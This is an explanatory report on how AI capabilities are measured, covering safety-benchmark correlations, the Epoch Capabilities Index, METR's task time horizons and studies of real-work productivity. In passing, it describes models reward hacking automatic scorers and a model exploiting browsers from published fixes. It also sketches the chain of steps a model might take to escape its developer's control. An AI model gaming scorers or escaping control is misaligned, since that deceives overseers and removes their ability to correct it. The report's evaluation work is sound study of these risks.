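| QuALITY | Methods for supervising AI, using questions on long texts | 89% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Not repeating common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating people alike regardless of age, gender and race | 33% |
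| Human-written jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests despite tricks | −31% |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's opinion | −67% |
| WMDP, biology part | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

For comparison, scores on the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, correlate at about 82%. By that standard, ETHICS and TruthfulQA are close to being tests of general ability. Around half of the safety benchmarks that Ren and colleagues examined were strongly correlated with general ability or training compute.

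A company can therefore raise its safety scores without doing any safety work. If it trains a bigger model on more text, the model learns more facts and its TruthfulQA score rises. The company then presents the higher score as a safety improvement in its launch announcement, though the same training may have made the model more inclined to flatter users and more knowledgeable about pathogens. Ren and colleagues criticise Google DeepMind for reporting as a safety result a part of the bias test BBQ that the test's designers had included as a reading-comprehension control. Scores on that part have a 77% correlation with general ability.

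Sometimes the scoring rule alone determines what a test measures. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right about 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. On MMLU, the Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a 96% correlation with accuracy, while the root-mean-square calibration error had a 20% correlation. The Brier score combines calibration with accuracy, so more capable models get better Brier scores even if their confidence is no better calibrated.

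An improvement can be valuable even when the correlation is high, since a model that repeats fewer falsehoods is better for its users whatever the cause. Ren and colleagues object to counting this as progress in safety, because it would have arrived anyway and takes attention from problems that more ability does not solve. With only 26 models, the 62% correlation they report for Chatbot Arena could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 80%. The correlations at the two ends of the table are too large for this uncertainty to matter much.

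### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The common factor that causes trouble for safety tests is useful for building a single measure of ability. If models' scores on most tests rise and fall together, one number can summarise much of their performance. According to Epoch AI, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) does this with 41 benchmarks. It is based on a method that Ho and colleagues developed with funding from Google DeepMind. That method borrows from research on exams, whose examiners have long needed to compare students who sat different papers.

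The method gives every model a capability, C, and every benchmark a difficulty, D. It also gives each benchmark a slope, α, for how sharply scores rise as capability passes the difficulty. The current formula, from Epoch AI, is:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty should score 50%. Researchers observe only the scores, so a computer searches for the values of C, D and α that best fit all of them.

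To see how this links models that never took the same test, suppose there are two tests, one easy and one hard, both with a slope of 0.1. Model A takes only the easy test, model C takes only the hard one, and model B takes both.

| | Easy test (difficulty 130) | Hard test (difficulty 160) | Estimated capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | not taken | 130 |
| Model B | 88% | 27% | 150 |
| Model C | not taken | 73% | 170 |

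Scores on the easy test put B 20 points above A, and scores on the hard test put C 20 points above B. C is therefore 40 points above A, and the hard test is 30 points harder than the easy one. With dozens of tests and many models, these comparisons overlap, so the results don't depend entirely on any one of them.

The slope affects which models a test can separate. Two tests in the index, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, have the same estimated difficulty of 145.4 but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. Raising the expected score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 points of capability on WeirdML but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. By the formula, models with capabilities of 169 and 174 should score 99.3% and 99.8% on ARC-AGI, so that test can no longer separate them. The index needs a steady supply of harder tests to keep separating the most capable models. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie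 between 10% and 90%.

The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, much as Celsius fixed his by the freezing and boiling points of water. A model at 160 is ahead of GPT-5 by half as much as GPT-5 is ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but that doesn't make it 7% more capable than GPT-5.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set the record of 174 in November 2026, beating the previous high of 169 set by GPT-6 Astra, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released about a week after Fable 5.2, roughly matched it. Epoch AI finds that the best score had been rising by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Fable 5.2 came out 15 months after GPT-5 and scored 24 points higher, while the trend predicted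 a gain of about 18. This may mean progress is speeding up, but Bogaart and colleagues caution that it is one data point.

Scores on the index can also change after publication. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* put GPT-6 Astra at 166, three points below its November score. Epoch AI had changed its statistical method since November, but that moved scores by only about one point on average for models stronger than GPT-4, so the rest of the drop probably came from new test results. The new method also makes the uncertainty clearer. Under it, GPT-6 Astra had a 99% chance of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1, but only a 72% chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5. A headline that ranked Astra first would omit the 28% chance that Opus 5.5 was at least as capable.

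### What merging fixes and what it averages away

Merging tests into an index solves several of the problems above. The index can still distinguish between models when one of its tests saturates, and it can compare models released years apart. A contaminated test or a faulty answer key has a limited effect on the index when there are 40 other tests. An index is also harder to game, because a company that trains its model for one benchmark raises its overall score only a little.

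Ho and colleagues used a single number for simplicity, though they acknowledge that it cannot really capture what a model can do. The original version of their index covered 179 models and explained about 81% of the variation in results on tests with more than 40 scores. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench and worse on GeoBench, which involves images, while Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse, probably because the companies had put their effort into different skills.

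Epoch AI also publishes separate indexes for software engineering and mathematics, which can reverse the overall ranking. In Jaeho Lee's comparison, GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 overall by 166 to 164 and set a record of 170 in mathematics, but Fable 5.1 led in software by 167 to 164. Rival indexes weight abilities differently. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks Fable 5.2 ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra overall, but Astra leads in robotics and in a test of scientific work on a computer.

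A customer may not need the individual scores behind an index, but a safety regulator may. If a model's score on one of 40 tests jumps from 20% to 80%, a plain average rises by only 1.5 points. The ECI is more complicated than an average, but it dilutes the change in much the same way. The index would hardly move even if that test were about designing pathogens, in which case the jump would matter far more than anything else in the index.

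In most general-purpose models, dangerous knowledge rises with overall ability, as the WMDP correlations show, so the index gives a fair first estimate of how much a chatbot has. It fails for exceptions that include some of the most worrying models. Small biology models trained on DNA cannot answer exam questions in law or mathematics, so they can't be placed on the index. General models can be exceptions too. Bogaart and colleagues describe an experiment in which GLM 5.3, an open-weight model that does not lead the index, broke into six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It used published security fixes to work out how to attack browsers that had not yet received them, an ability that needs a separate test.

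### Risks that scores showed and hid

Benchmarks gave the public its clearest early evidence of how fast models were improving. GPT-3 got under half of MMLU's questions right in 2020, and GPT-4 got 86% right in 2023. People could see what that meant for exams and for jobs that depend on book learning without understanding neural networks or trusting a company's description of its own product. On SWE-bench, which tests programming, scores rose from 2% to 80% in under two and a half years. That was a warning about both employment and computer security, since a model that can find and fix a fault in unfamiliar code has much of the skill needed to exploit one.

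Scores are much worse at showing whether a model is reliable. A score of 90% could mean that a model always fails the same tenth of the questions, or that it fails any given question one time in ten. The first kind of model is easier to use safely because people can learn what not to ask it, while the second could fail on any question. If the second kind of model has to complete ten steps in a row, with an independent 10% chance of a serious mistake at each, it will finish correctly only about 35% of the time.

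Exam scores also don't measure how a model tends to behave. Two models can both score 90% on GPQA even if one labels its guesses as guesses and the other makes up a reference.

The benchmarks are also a poor measure of autonomy, the ability to pursue a goal for hours without help. Lee points out that most of them use tasks that are well defined, self-contained and easy to check, whereas much real work depends on other people and has goals that change. In November 2026 Epoch AI gave six models, including the two at the top of its index, some of its own staff's tasks. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

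The index is also hard to interpret, because few people can picture what another 14 points would let a model do. Ho and colleagues concede that their capability number means little by itself, so they converted it into the length of task a model could finish.

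## Task time horizon

In March 2025 METR, a research group in Berkeley, proposed rating AI models by the length of task they can finish, measured by how long the work takes a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) calls this the time horizon. A model with a 50% time horizon of one hour should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour. Because the measure is a length of time, it is easier to picture than a point on an index.

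METR's chart of time horizons against release dates reached people who had never looked at a benchmark. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes a Google DeepMind engineer who called the chart "many people's first introduction" to the case that AI would matter a great deal. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) note that the New York Times compared the chart to Moore's law. They also credit the chart with encouraging calls to slow AI development, including from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the US senator Bernie Sanders.

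### How METR produces the number

METR began by assembling 170 tasks. Of these, 97 came from HCAST, a set of problems in software, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning that take people between a minute and about 30 hours. Seven came from RE-Bench, whose research-engineering problems take about eight hours each. METR wrote the other 66 itself. These are single-step tasks that take people one to 30 seconds, short enough for a weak model like GPT-2 to get a measurable score.

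| Human time | Example task |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Pick out the shell script from four file names |
| 1 minute | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia |
| 9 minutes | Find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation |
| 56 minutes | Write a program to convert data between two formats, working out the rules from examples |
| 8 hours | Rewrite a tool for testing trading strategies to run 30 times faster on a graphics chip |

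Next, METR timed people doing the tasks. For most of the longer ones, it hired contractors with about five years of experience on average, recorded their screens to prevent cheating, and paid bonuses for success and speed. Its own staff did the very short ones. The paper draws on more than 800 attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. Many of the attempts on the longer tasks failed. According to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a review of the paper, people gave up, submitted wrong answers or ran out of time after eight hours.

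METR measured a task's length as the geometric mean of the times people took to complete it successfully, leaving out failed attempts. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. Using the geometric mean keeps one slow worker from dominating the result, and it makes tasks look a little shorter. METR's researchers estimated the length of 21 HCAST tasks that had no usable human time. For RE-Bench, they fixed the length at eight hours and set the pass mark at the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours.

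METR then gave the same tasks to the models. A model cannot run a program by itself, so METR connects it to a scaffold, software that lets it type commands and read the results. In the original study, each model made about eight attempts per task. METR scored every result as a success or a failure, so a model that got most of the way through a research problem usually scored zero. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, staff now adjust the scaffold on a small separate set of tasks, then run the model six times on each task in the main set. Reviewers look for reward hacking, in which a model satisfies the automatic scorer without doing the work. The process takes at least a week or two.

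The last step is to fit a curve for each model:

success = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log2 h − log2 t)))

The curve has the same shape as the one behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, with the human time t in place of a task's difficulty and the model's 50% time horizon h in place of its capability. The parameter β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The formula uses logarithms so that going from one minute to two counts the same as going from one hour to two.

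Suppose the horizon h is 60 minutes and β is 0.7. A 15-minute task is two doublings shorter, so the expected success rate is 1 / (1 + exp(−1.4)), or about 80%.

| Human time for the task | Expected success |
|---|---|
| 7.5 minutes | 89% |
| 15 minutes | 80% |
| 30 minutes | 67% |
| 1 hour | 50% |
| 2 hours | 33% |
| 4 hours | 20% |
| 8 hours | 11% |

Kwa and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in their study, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, meaning that it succeeded about half the time on tasks that take skilled people that long. Its 80% horizon was about 15 minutes. A company that needs work done right four times out of five would therefore have to give the model tasks much shorter than the headline figure of 59 minutes.

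The curve hides a lot of variation among tasks of similar length. GPT-5's horizon was a little over two hours when METR looked at its results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. The model succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The time a task takes people tracks its difficulty on average, but doesn't reliably predict whether a given model can do it.

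### From one hour to 27

Kwa and colleagues measured 13 models released between 2019 and early 2025. GPT-2's horizon was about two seconds, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was 59 minutes. The horizon of the best models doubled every 212 days, or about seven months, over that period, with a 95% range of 171 to 249 days.

"Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks" also examined why models failed. In 12 of 31 failed runs, a version of GPT-4 kept repeating an action that had already failed. OpenAI's later reasoning model o1 did this in only 2 of 32 failed runs, although it more often gave up early or submitted work without checking it. The better models got further partly because they could recover from their mistakes, which a benchmark of single exam questions barely tests.

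Kwa and colleagues calculated that, if the trend continued, models would reach a horizon of one working month (167 hours) between late 2028 and early 2031. Growth looked faster among models from 2024 alone, with a doubling time of about three months, but METR had too few of these models to trust that figure.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, expanded the set to 228 tasks. METR added 73, removed 15 and revised 53, mostly because the old versions were confusing, badly scored or easy to cheat on. It then re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

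| Model | Original tasks (minutes) | Time Horizon 1.1 (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

On the new tasks, older models came out weaker and newer ones stronger, so the trend became steeper. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although the models themselves had not changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, and it has no strict rule for which tasks belong in the set. Some of the apparent speed of AI progress therefore depends on which tasks METR included.

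The next large revision came on November 20, 2026, when *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported a doubling time of 3.6 months and horizons of up to 27 hours for public models. It used new, harder tasks whose answers a computer can check. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) repeats a news report that put the horizon at about a work week, but 27 hours is closer to three and a half working days.

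The change in doubling time matters more than it may seem to, because growth compounds.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth per year | A one-hour horizon after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 paper, models since 2019 | 212 days | 3.3-fold | 11 hours |
| Time Horizon 1.1, models since 2023 | 131 days | 7-fold | 48 hours |
| Time Horizon 1.1, models since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | 300 hours |
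| November 2026 report | 3.6 months | 10-fold | 100 hours |

At the original rate, the one-hour horizon of March 2025 would have grown to about seven hours by November 2026. METR measured 27 hours, nearly four times as long. From there, models would reach a one-month horizon around September 2027 if the 3.6-month doubling continues, or in mid-2028 if growth returns to the original rate. Even the later date is a few months before the earliest one in the 2025 paper.

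It is unclear whether the faster rate will last. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on the January figures, attributes the speed-up to reinforcement learning and predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once this training takes up a sizable share of developers' compute. The November doubling time is longer than the 89-day estimate but still far shorter than seven months. The tasks changed between the 89-day estimate and the November one, so the difference is weak evidence of a slowdown.

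### Running out of long tasks

METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than the length at which a model succeeds half the time to estimate that length. If a model passes most of the longest tasks available, its fitted success curve crosses 50% somewhere beyond them, and many different curves fit the results almost equally well.

According to METR's *February 2026 progress report*, most of the tasks used to estimate the original horizons took people eight hours or less. Time Horizon 1.1 increased the number of tasks that take eight hours or longer from 14 to 31, which lowered the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Ajeya Cotra of METR reports that the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, solved 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. METR's range for its horizon was about 5 to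 66 hours, from no higher than the central estimate for Opus 4.5 to more than a week's work.

METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its public chart in May 2026, warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. It then didn't update the chart for six months, during which developers released some of their strongest models. Cotra no longer thought it very plausible that agents at the end of 2026 would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks. METR later measured a time horizon of 27 hours, only slightly above 24, though on a different and harder set of tasks.

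Making longer tasks is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates the cost of 50 new tasks that each take a person 32 hours. Having two people attempt each one would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost over $1 million, not counting the work of designing the tasks. Some attempts would fail, and METR would have to pay for more. For the 31 long tasks in Time Horizon 1.1, METR had measured human times for only 5 and relied on estimates for the rest.

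Errors in the estimates of how long tasks take humans could bias the trend as well as individual scores. Thomas Kwa, the 2025 paper's lead author, wrote in a later note for METR that random errors in these times hardly affect the doubling time, because the tasks span a roughly 10,000-fold range of lengths. But he also relayed a concern from his colleague Tom Cunningham that if METR consistently overestimates the length of long tasks, it will overstate recent models' progress, and part of the acceleration in 2025 could be an error.

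An independent check supports the trend more than it supports the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, re-ran the analysis while treating human times as uncertain, and the doubling time never moved by more than 10%. But counting people's failed attempts as evidence that a task is longer than it looks raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. If the people METR timed were consistently fast or slow, by as much as individuals typically differ, every horizon would move by a factor of 2.3. ErnestScribbler also could not rule out that METR assigned stronger people to harder tasks, which would make those tasks look too short and could change the doubling time too.

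The statistical method also adds uncertainty. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a mistake in the curve-fitting. Correcting it cut the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20% and affected older ones less. METR observes that such modelling choices matter more as models approach the top of the task set.

Kwa advises taking the error bars literally. When METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, he had no idea whether the true value was closer to three and a half hours or six and a half. He also thinks it makes no sense to care whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the last one. Comparisons between models are somewhat more reliable than individual scores, since an unusually easy set of tasks would raise all their scores.

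Nguyen and Fithian estimated from the data how difficulty for AI rises with human time, instead of assuming that every doubling adds the same amount. They found that difficulty barely rises between about 2 and 30 minutes, near the middle of the scale. Their curves predicted success on unseen tasks better than METR's did. On their estimate, a model that improves from 3 minutes to 30 has advanced much less than one that improves from 30 minutes to five hours, though both gains are tenfold and cover the same distance on METR's chart. The progress from GPT-4, at about four minutes, to models at 15 or 20 minutes may therefore have been quite small. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth itself.

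### Narrow tasks and messy work

METR's tasks come mainly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each comes with clear instructions and everything needed to finish it, and a computer can mark the result. Critics object that hardly any real job is like this, yet people read the chart as a forecast about jobs in general. Transformer notes that those who share it often imply that models may soon replace a large share of office workers.

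METR agrees with much of this. Its page explains that a horizon of eight hours would not let a model automate every job, because most jobs involve other people and many have goals that no program can score. When METR applied its method to other fields, it found similar exponential growth from very different starting points. Horizons in mathematics were close to those in software, but horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter. Kwa estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the physical world.

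The acceleration may be even narrower. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress since the arrival of reasoning models on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Developers have targeted those subjects, which suit reinforcement learning. In at least one set of software jobs, length does not seem to predict difficulty. OpenAI found no correlation between the price of a freelance programming job, which should rise with the hours it takes, and whether a model could do it, and Kwa says he still doesn't know why.

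To test whether results differed for messier work, Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 features of real work, such as limited resources, a changing environment or the need to coordinate with others in real time. Among tasks of the same length, each extra feature lowered a model's success rate by about 8 percentage points. But models improved about as fast on the messier tasks as on the tidier ones. On tasks of under an hour, success rose by 40 percentage points in both groups between 2023 and 2025.

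That result is reassuring for the trend, but it covers a limited range of tasks. The average task had about 3 of the 16 features, and none had more than 8. Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would have between 9 and 15. Nobody can tell from these data whether progress on such work follows the same trend.

Real jobs also require background knowledge. In a small experiment, METR asked contractors to fix problems in its own software and compared their times with those of the employees who maintained it. The contractors took 5 to 18 times longer. A repair that takes an employee half an hour could therefore count as a task of two and a half to nine hours if a contractor is timed instead. The models did about as well as their time horizons predicted when METR used the contractors' times, but worse than predicted when it used the employees' times. METR therefore suggests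 reading the task lengths on the chart as the time a new hire or freelancer would need, rather than an experienced member of the team.

The time horizon also depends on how success is judged. A program can pass every automatic test and still be useless to the people who asked for it, for example because nobody else can understand or maintain it. METR reports that models did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole rather than by automatic scores. A 50% horizon therefore doesn't measure the length of task at which a client would accept a model's work half the time.

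In November 2026, METR responded by adding work that needs judgement. In one exercise, models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers to assess. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the tests useful. In another, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results. The results of these exercises are not expressed in hours, so they will probably get less attention than the chart.

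Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, criticizes the forecasts that others have built on METR's data. Naam used figures from OpenAI and Google on how often their models complete real internal work to estimate the length of task the models finish 80% of the time. The estimates were about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. One extrapolation of METR's chart, which used Epoch AI's index to fill in models METR had not measured, had put the figure at 26.7 hours, or 133 times the OpenAI estimate.

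That comparison is a little unfair to METR, which measured 27 hours at 50% success rather than 80%. If success falls off as steeply as in the worked example above, 27 hours at 50% corresponds to about seven hours at 80%, and the gap with OpenAI's internal figure would still be about 35-fold. Part of the gap may come from whose time defines a task's length, since METR's contractors were much slower than people who knew the code. Naam also considers whether some of the internal tasks were impossible for anyone. Even so, the internal figures are a good reason not to use METR's horizons as a direct estimate of what a company can hand over to a model.

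Developers could also train for the test. If METR had spread its 228 tasks evenly between one second and 30 hours, there would be only about 14 for each doubling of length. A developer whose model was stuck at a four-hour horizon could train it on the few kinds of problem that take people four to eight hours, and the model's horizon might rise a good deal while its ability at other long work hardly changed. The developer would not need to see METR's tasks to do this, because their general subjects are public.

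METR keeps most of the tasks secret so that models do not train on them. It also draws them from many families of similar problems and gives less weight to each task in a large family. Kwa concedes that this only partly solves the problem. Any task that a program can grade can also be used for training, and developers train heavily on such tasks. A test that did not overstate the models' abilities at all would have to be more realistic than the developers' own training material, which is hard for a small nonprofit.

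### Hours of human work, not hours alone

The hours in a time horizon measure how long a person would need to do a task. People often take an eight-hour horizon to mean that a model can work by itself for eight hours, a reading METR explicitly rejects on its page. Models are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete, partly because they can write a program in one go instead of building it up by trial and error. A model might finish an eight-hour task in one hour. Running all night without making progress would not raise a model's horizon.

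The parts of a long task must also depend on one another. METR does not count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do one each. It means something more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers what has already failed.

A long horizon doesn't mean that a company can hand over every shorter task. Where mistakes are costly or hard to spot, Kwa thinks a model may need to succeed at least 98% of the time before automation is worthwhile. If models improve and need help half as often, each remaining failure may be more complicated and take a person longer to sort out. Estimating time saved from a horizon would also require knowing how long people spend writing instructions, waiting and checking the output. METR's separate trial of developer productivity came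 closer to measuring this.

Very long horizons may not have a clear meaning. A three-year project normally involves colleagues and a manager who comments on the work. None of METR's tasks involves talking to a person, so, as Kwa points out, the data don't show whether a model with a three-year horizon could do the project alone or only with the usual supervision.

### Risks the horizon showed and hid

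The time horizon drew attention to autonomous action. Many harms that worry safety researchers require a long chain of dependent steps. To spread beyond its developer's control, for instance, a model might have to break into a computer, copy its own files there, find a way to pay for more machines and fix whatever goes wrong. When the horizon of the best models rose from minutes to hours, the public could see that such chains were becoming more feasible, even though METR's tasks did not include most of the steps.

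The time horizon measure also brought the automation of AI research into public debate. METR's tasks include training models and speeding up code, which are part of an AI company's daily work. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, called the chart the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI. But the extrapolation depends on assumptions that can't be derived from the chart. Kwa notes that in the group's forecasting model, the date of the first fully automated programmer moves between 2028 and 2050 depending on one setting, which controls how much harder or easier each successive doubling becomes. There is little data on what that setting should be.

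Time horizon barely reflects the harm a model can do through short tasks. A person can write a convincing fraudulent email in ten minutes, and a model with a ten-minute horizon can write one too. The model is dangerous because it can write a million of them, each suited to its target. Extending its horizon to ten hours might hardly change the damage. The measure also barely reflects the harm of a short answer that gives someone the one missing fact for making a poison.

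METR's definition of a task also leaves out much of what many agents can do together. Suppose ten thousand copies of a model each search a different program for security flaws, and each search would take a person an hour. METR's rule treats this as a one-hour task done ten thousand times, because the work splits into independent pieces. But a government agency responsible for the software would receive, in one afternoon, results that would have taken several skilled people more than a year to produce.

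The time horizon also can't reliably measure rare failures. With the steepness used earlier, the formula gives a 99% horizon of only 38 seconds for a model with a 50% horizon of one hour, and about 17 minutes for a model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours. Neither figure is very reliable, because the curve has only two adjustable numbers and the results near 50% largely determine its shape. Kwa estimates that measuring 99% reliability would take about 300 very different tasks in every range of lengths. The tasks would also have to be nearly perfect. If 2% of them were broken, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would be zero. The horizon also counts all failures equally, so stopping to ask for help lowers it as much as deleting a customer's database.

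The time horizon also leaves out cost. METR checks that each model has a large enough token budget to do its best, which is sensible for finding out what is possible. But one model could cost ten times as much as another to reach the same horizon. That difference affects who can afford to use them, for good or ill, and whether an employer would save money by doing so.

The time horizon measures a model's disposition no better than the earlier metrics did, and the scoring can remove evidence of that disposition. METR's reviewers look for runs in which a model tricked the scorer, and they can change the results of those runs. If they mark them as failures, a model that cheats whenever a task is too hard gets the same horizon as one that admits it could not finish.

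## Measures of real work and of AI speeding up AI research

By 2025 benchmark scores were rising faster than AI's effect on the economy. One reason, according to *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), is that designers often calibrate benchmarks to compare new models with old ones rather than with people.

AI companies had also started to use models in their own research. In autumn 2025 OpenAI set a goal of building an automated "research intern" within a year, meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. People who followed AI therefore wanted to know how much useful work models were doing, and how much of it went into building the next models. Researchers have tried to find out by grading samples of professional work, timing people with and without AI, and analysing companies' records of what their agents do.

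### Graded samples of professional work

OpenAI released GDPval in September 2025. It covers 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and mechanical engineers. Experienced people in each occupation supplied tasks based on work they had produced, such as a legal brief or a care plan. A model receives the request with any reference files and produces its own version. Another expert in the same occupation compares the model's version with the human one, without knowing which is which, and rates it as better, worse or about as good. The score is the share of tasks on which the model wins or ties. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest at launch, with just under 48%. Three months later, OpenAI reported about 71% for its own GPT-5.2.

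A model that scores 50% on GDPval is roughly level with the experts on those tasks, but it might still be hard to use in a real job. The tasks come with everything the model needs, whereas a lawyer usually has to find out what the client wants and revise the draft after a phone call. The score also treats all losses alike, whether the model's report was slightly clumsy or contained invented figures.

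The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, appeared a month later with a far lower number. It contains 240 projects, such as product animations and architectural plans, that freelancers had already completed in an average of about 29 hours. Evaluators compare the AI's version with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's as at least as good. The best agent at launch passed on 2.5% of projects.

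Newspapers could have reported either 48% or 2.5% as the share of work that AI could do in autumn 2025. Most of the gap probably comes from the choice of projects. The freelance jobs behind the 2.5% figure were several times longer than the tasks behind the 48% figure, and many required video, audio or 3D files, which models handled badly. Neither sample represents the whole economy, since both leave out physical work and nearly all work that depends on colleagues.

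Epoch AI built a smaller sample from 11 of its own tasks, including graphic design and planning research projects. No model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its staff. Hong and colleagues report that the leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned 65% of the marks on average. Partial marks are useful for tracking progress but a poor guide to time saved. If a chart meets two thirds of its requirements, somebody still has to find and fix the faults, which can take longer than starting again.

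### Timing people with and without AI

A randomised trial can measure the time saved directly. METR ran one from February to June 2025, with 16 experienced developers working on open-source projects they knew well. Developers listed their tasks in advance, METR randomly assigned each one to be done with or without AI tools, and the developers recorded how long it took. Without random assignment, they might have kept the easy tasks for the AI, making it look faster than it was. The trial covered 246 tasks, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2025).

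Tasks took developers 19% longer when they could use AI, but they believed AI had cut their time by about 20%. If a task would have taken 100 minutes without AI, it took them 119 minutes with AI, and they thought it had taken about 80.

The slowdown is uncertain, because the confidence interval ran from 2% to 39% and the participants were few and unusually expert in their own code. The study also tested tools from early 2025. The participants' misjudgement is still relevant, because companies continue to rely on staff surveys. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 report on the risks of automated research and found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. It criticised the sample size and the framing of the questions, and said that in its own experience well-calibrated answers are hard to get.

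METR began a larger trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The results, from METR (2026), looked quite different:

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original group of 16, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| 10 of the same people, from August 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| 47 new recruits, from August 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

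Both of the later intervals include zero, but METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than these figures. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, so some of the keenest AI users refused to join. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged others. Among those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take AI two hours and a person 20 hours. Another completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI.

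Timing also became unreliable. A developer may start an agent on one task and work on something else while it runs, which makes it unclear how many minutes the first task took.

An independent reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), suggests that the missing tasks matter. It estimated a 6% speed-up across the whole sample, but 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, the kind of task they were most likely to hold back. The reanalysis cannot measure the speed-up on tasks that nobody submitted.

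METR has considered paying more for shorter, more intensive experiments, or giving everyone a fixed set of tasks. It could also assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing. That would stop developers from picking tasks to suit the tool, but even fewer AI enthusiasts would agree to take part.

### What the companies report

AI companies can study their own staff's records instead of recruiting volunteers. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes an AI classifier that goes through researchers' sessions with coding agents, estimates how long each task would have taken a person, and judges whether the agent succeeded. OpenAI leaves out sessions whose outcome is uncertain.

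OpenAI updated the figures on November 18 in a second post, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*. Its agents completed an estimated 46% of delegated two-to-four-hour tasks without human intervention in October, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the share rose from 13% to 35%, as The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports.

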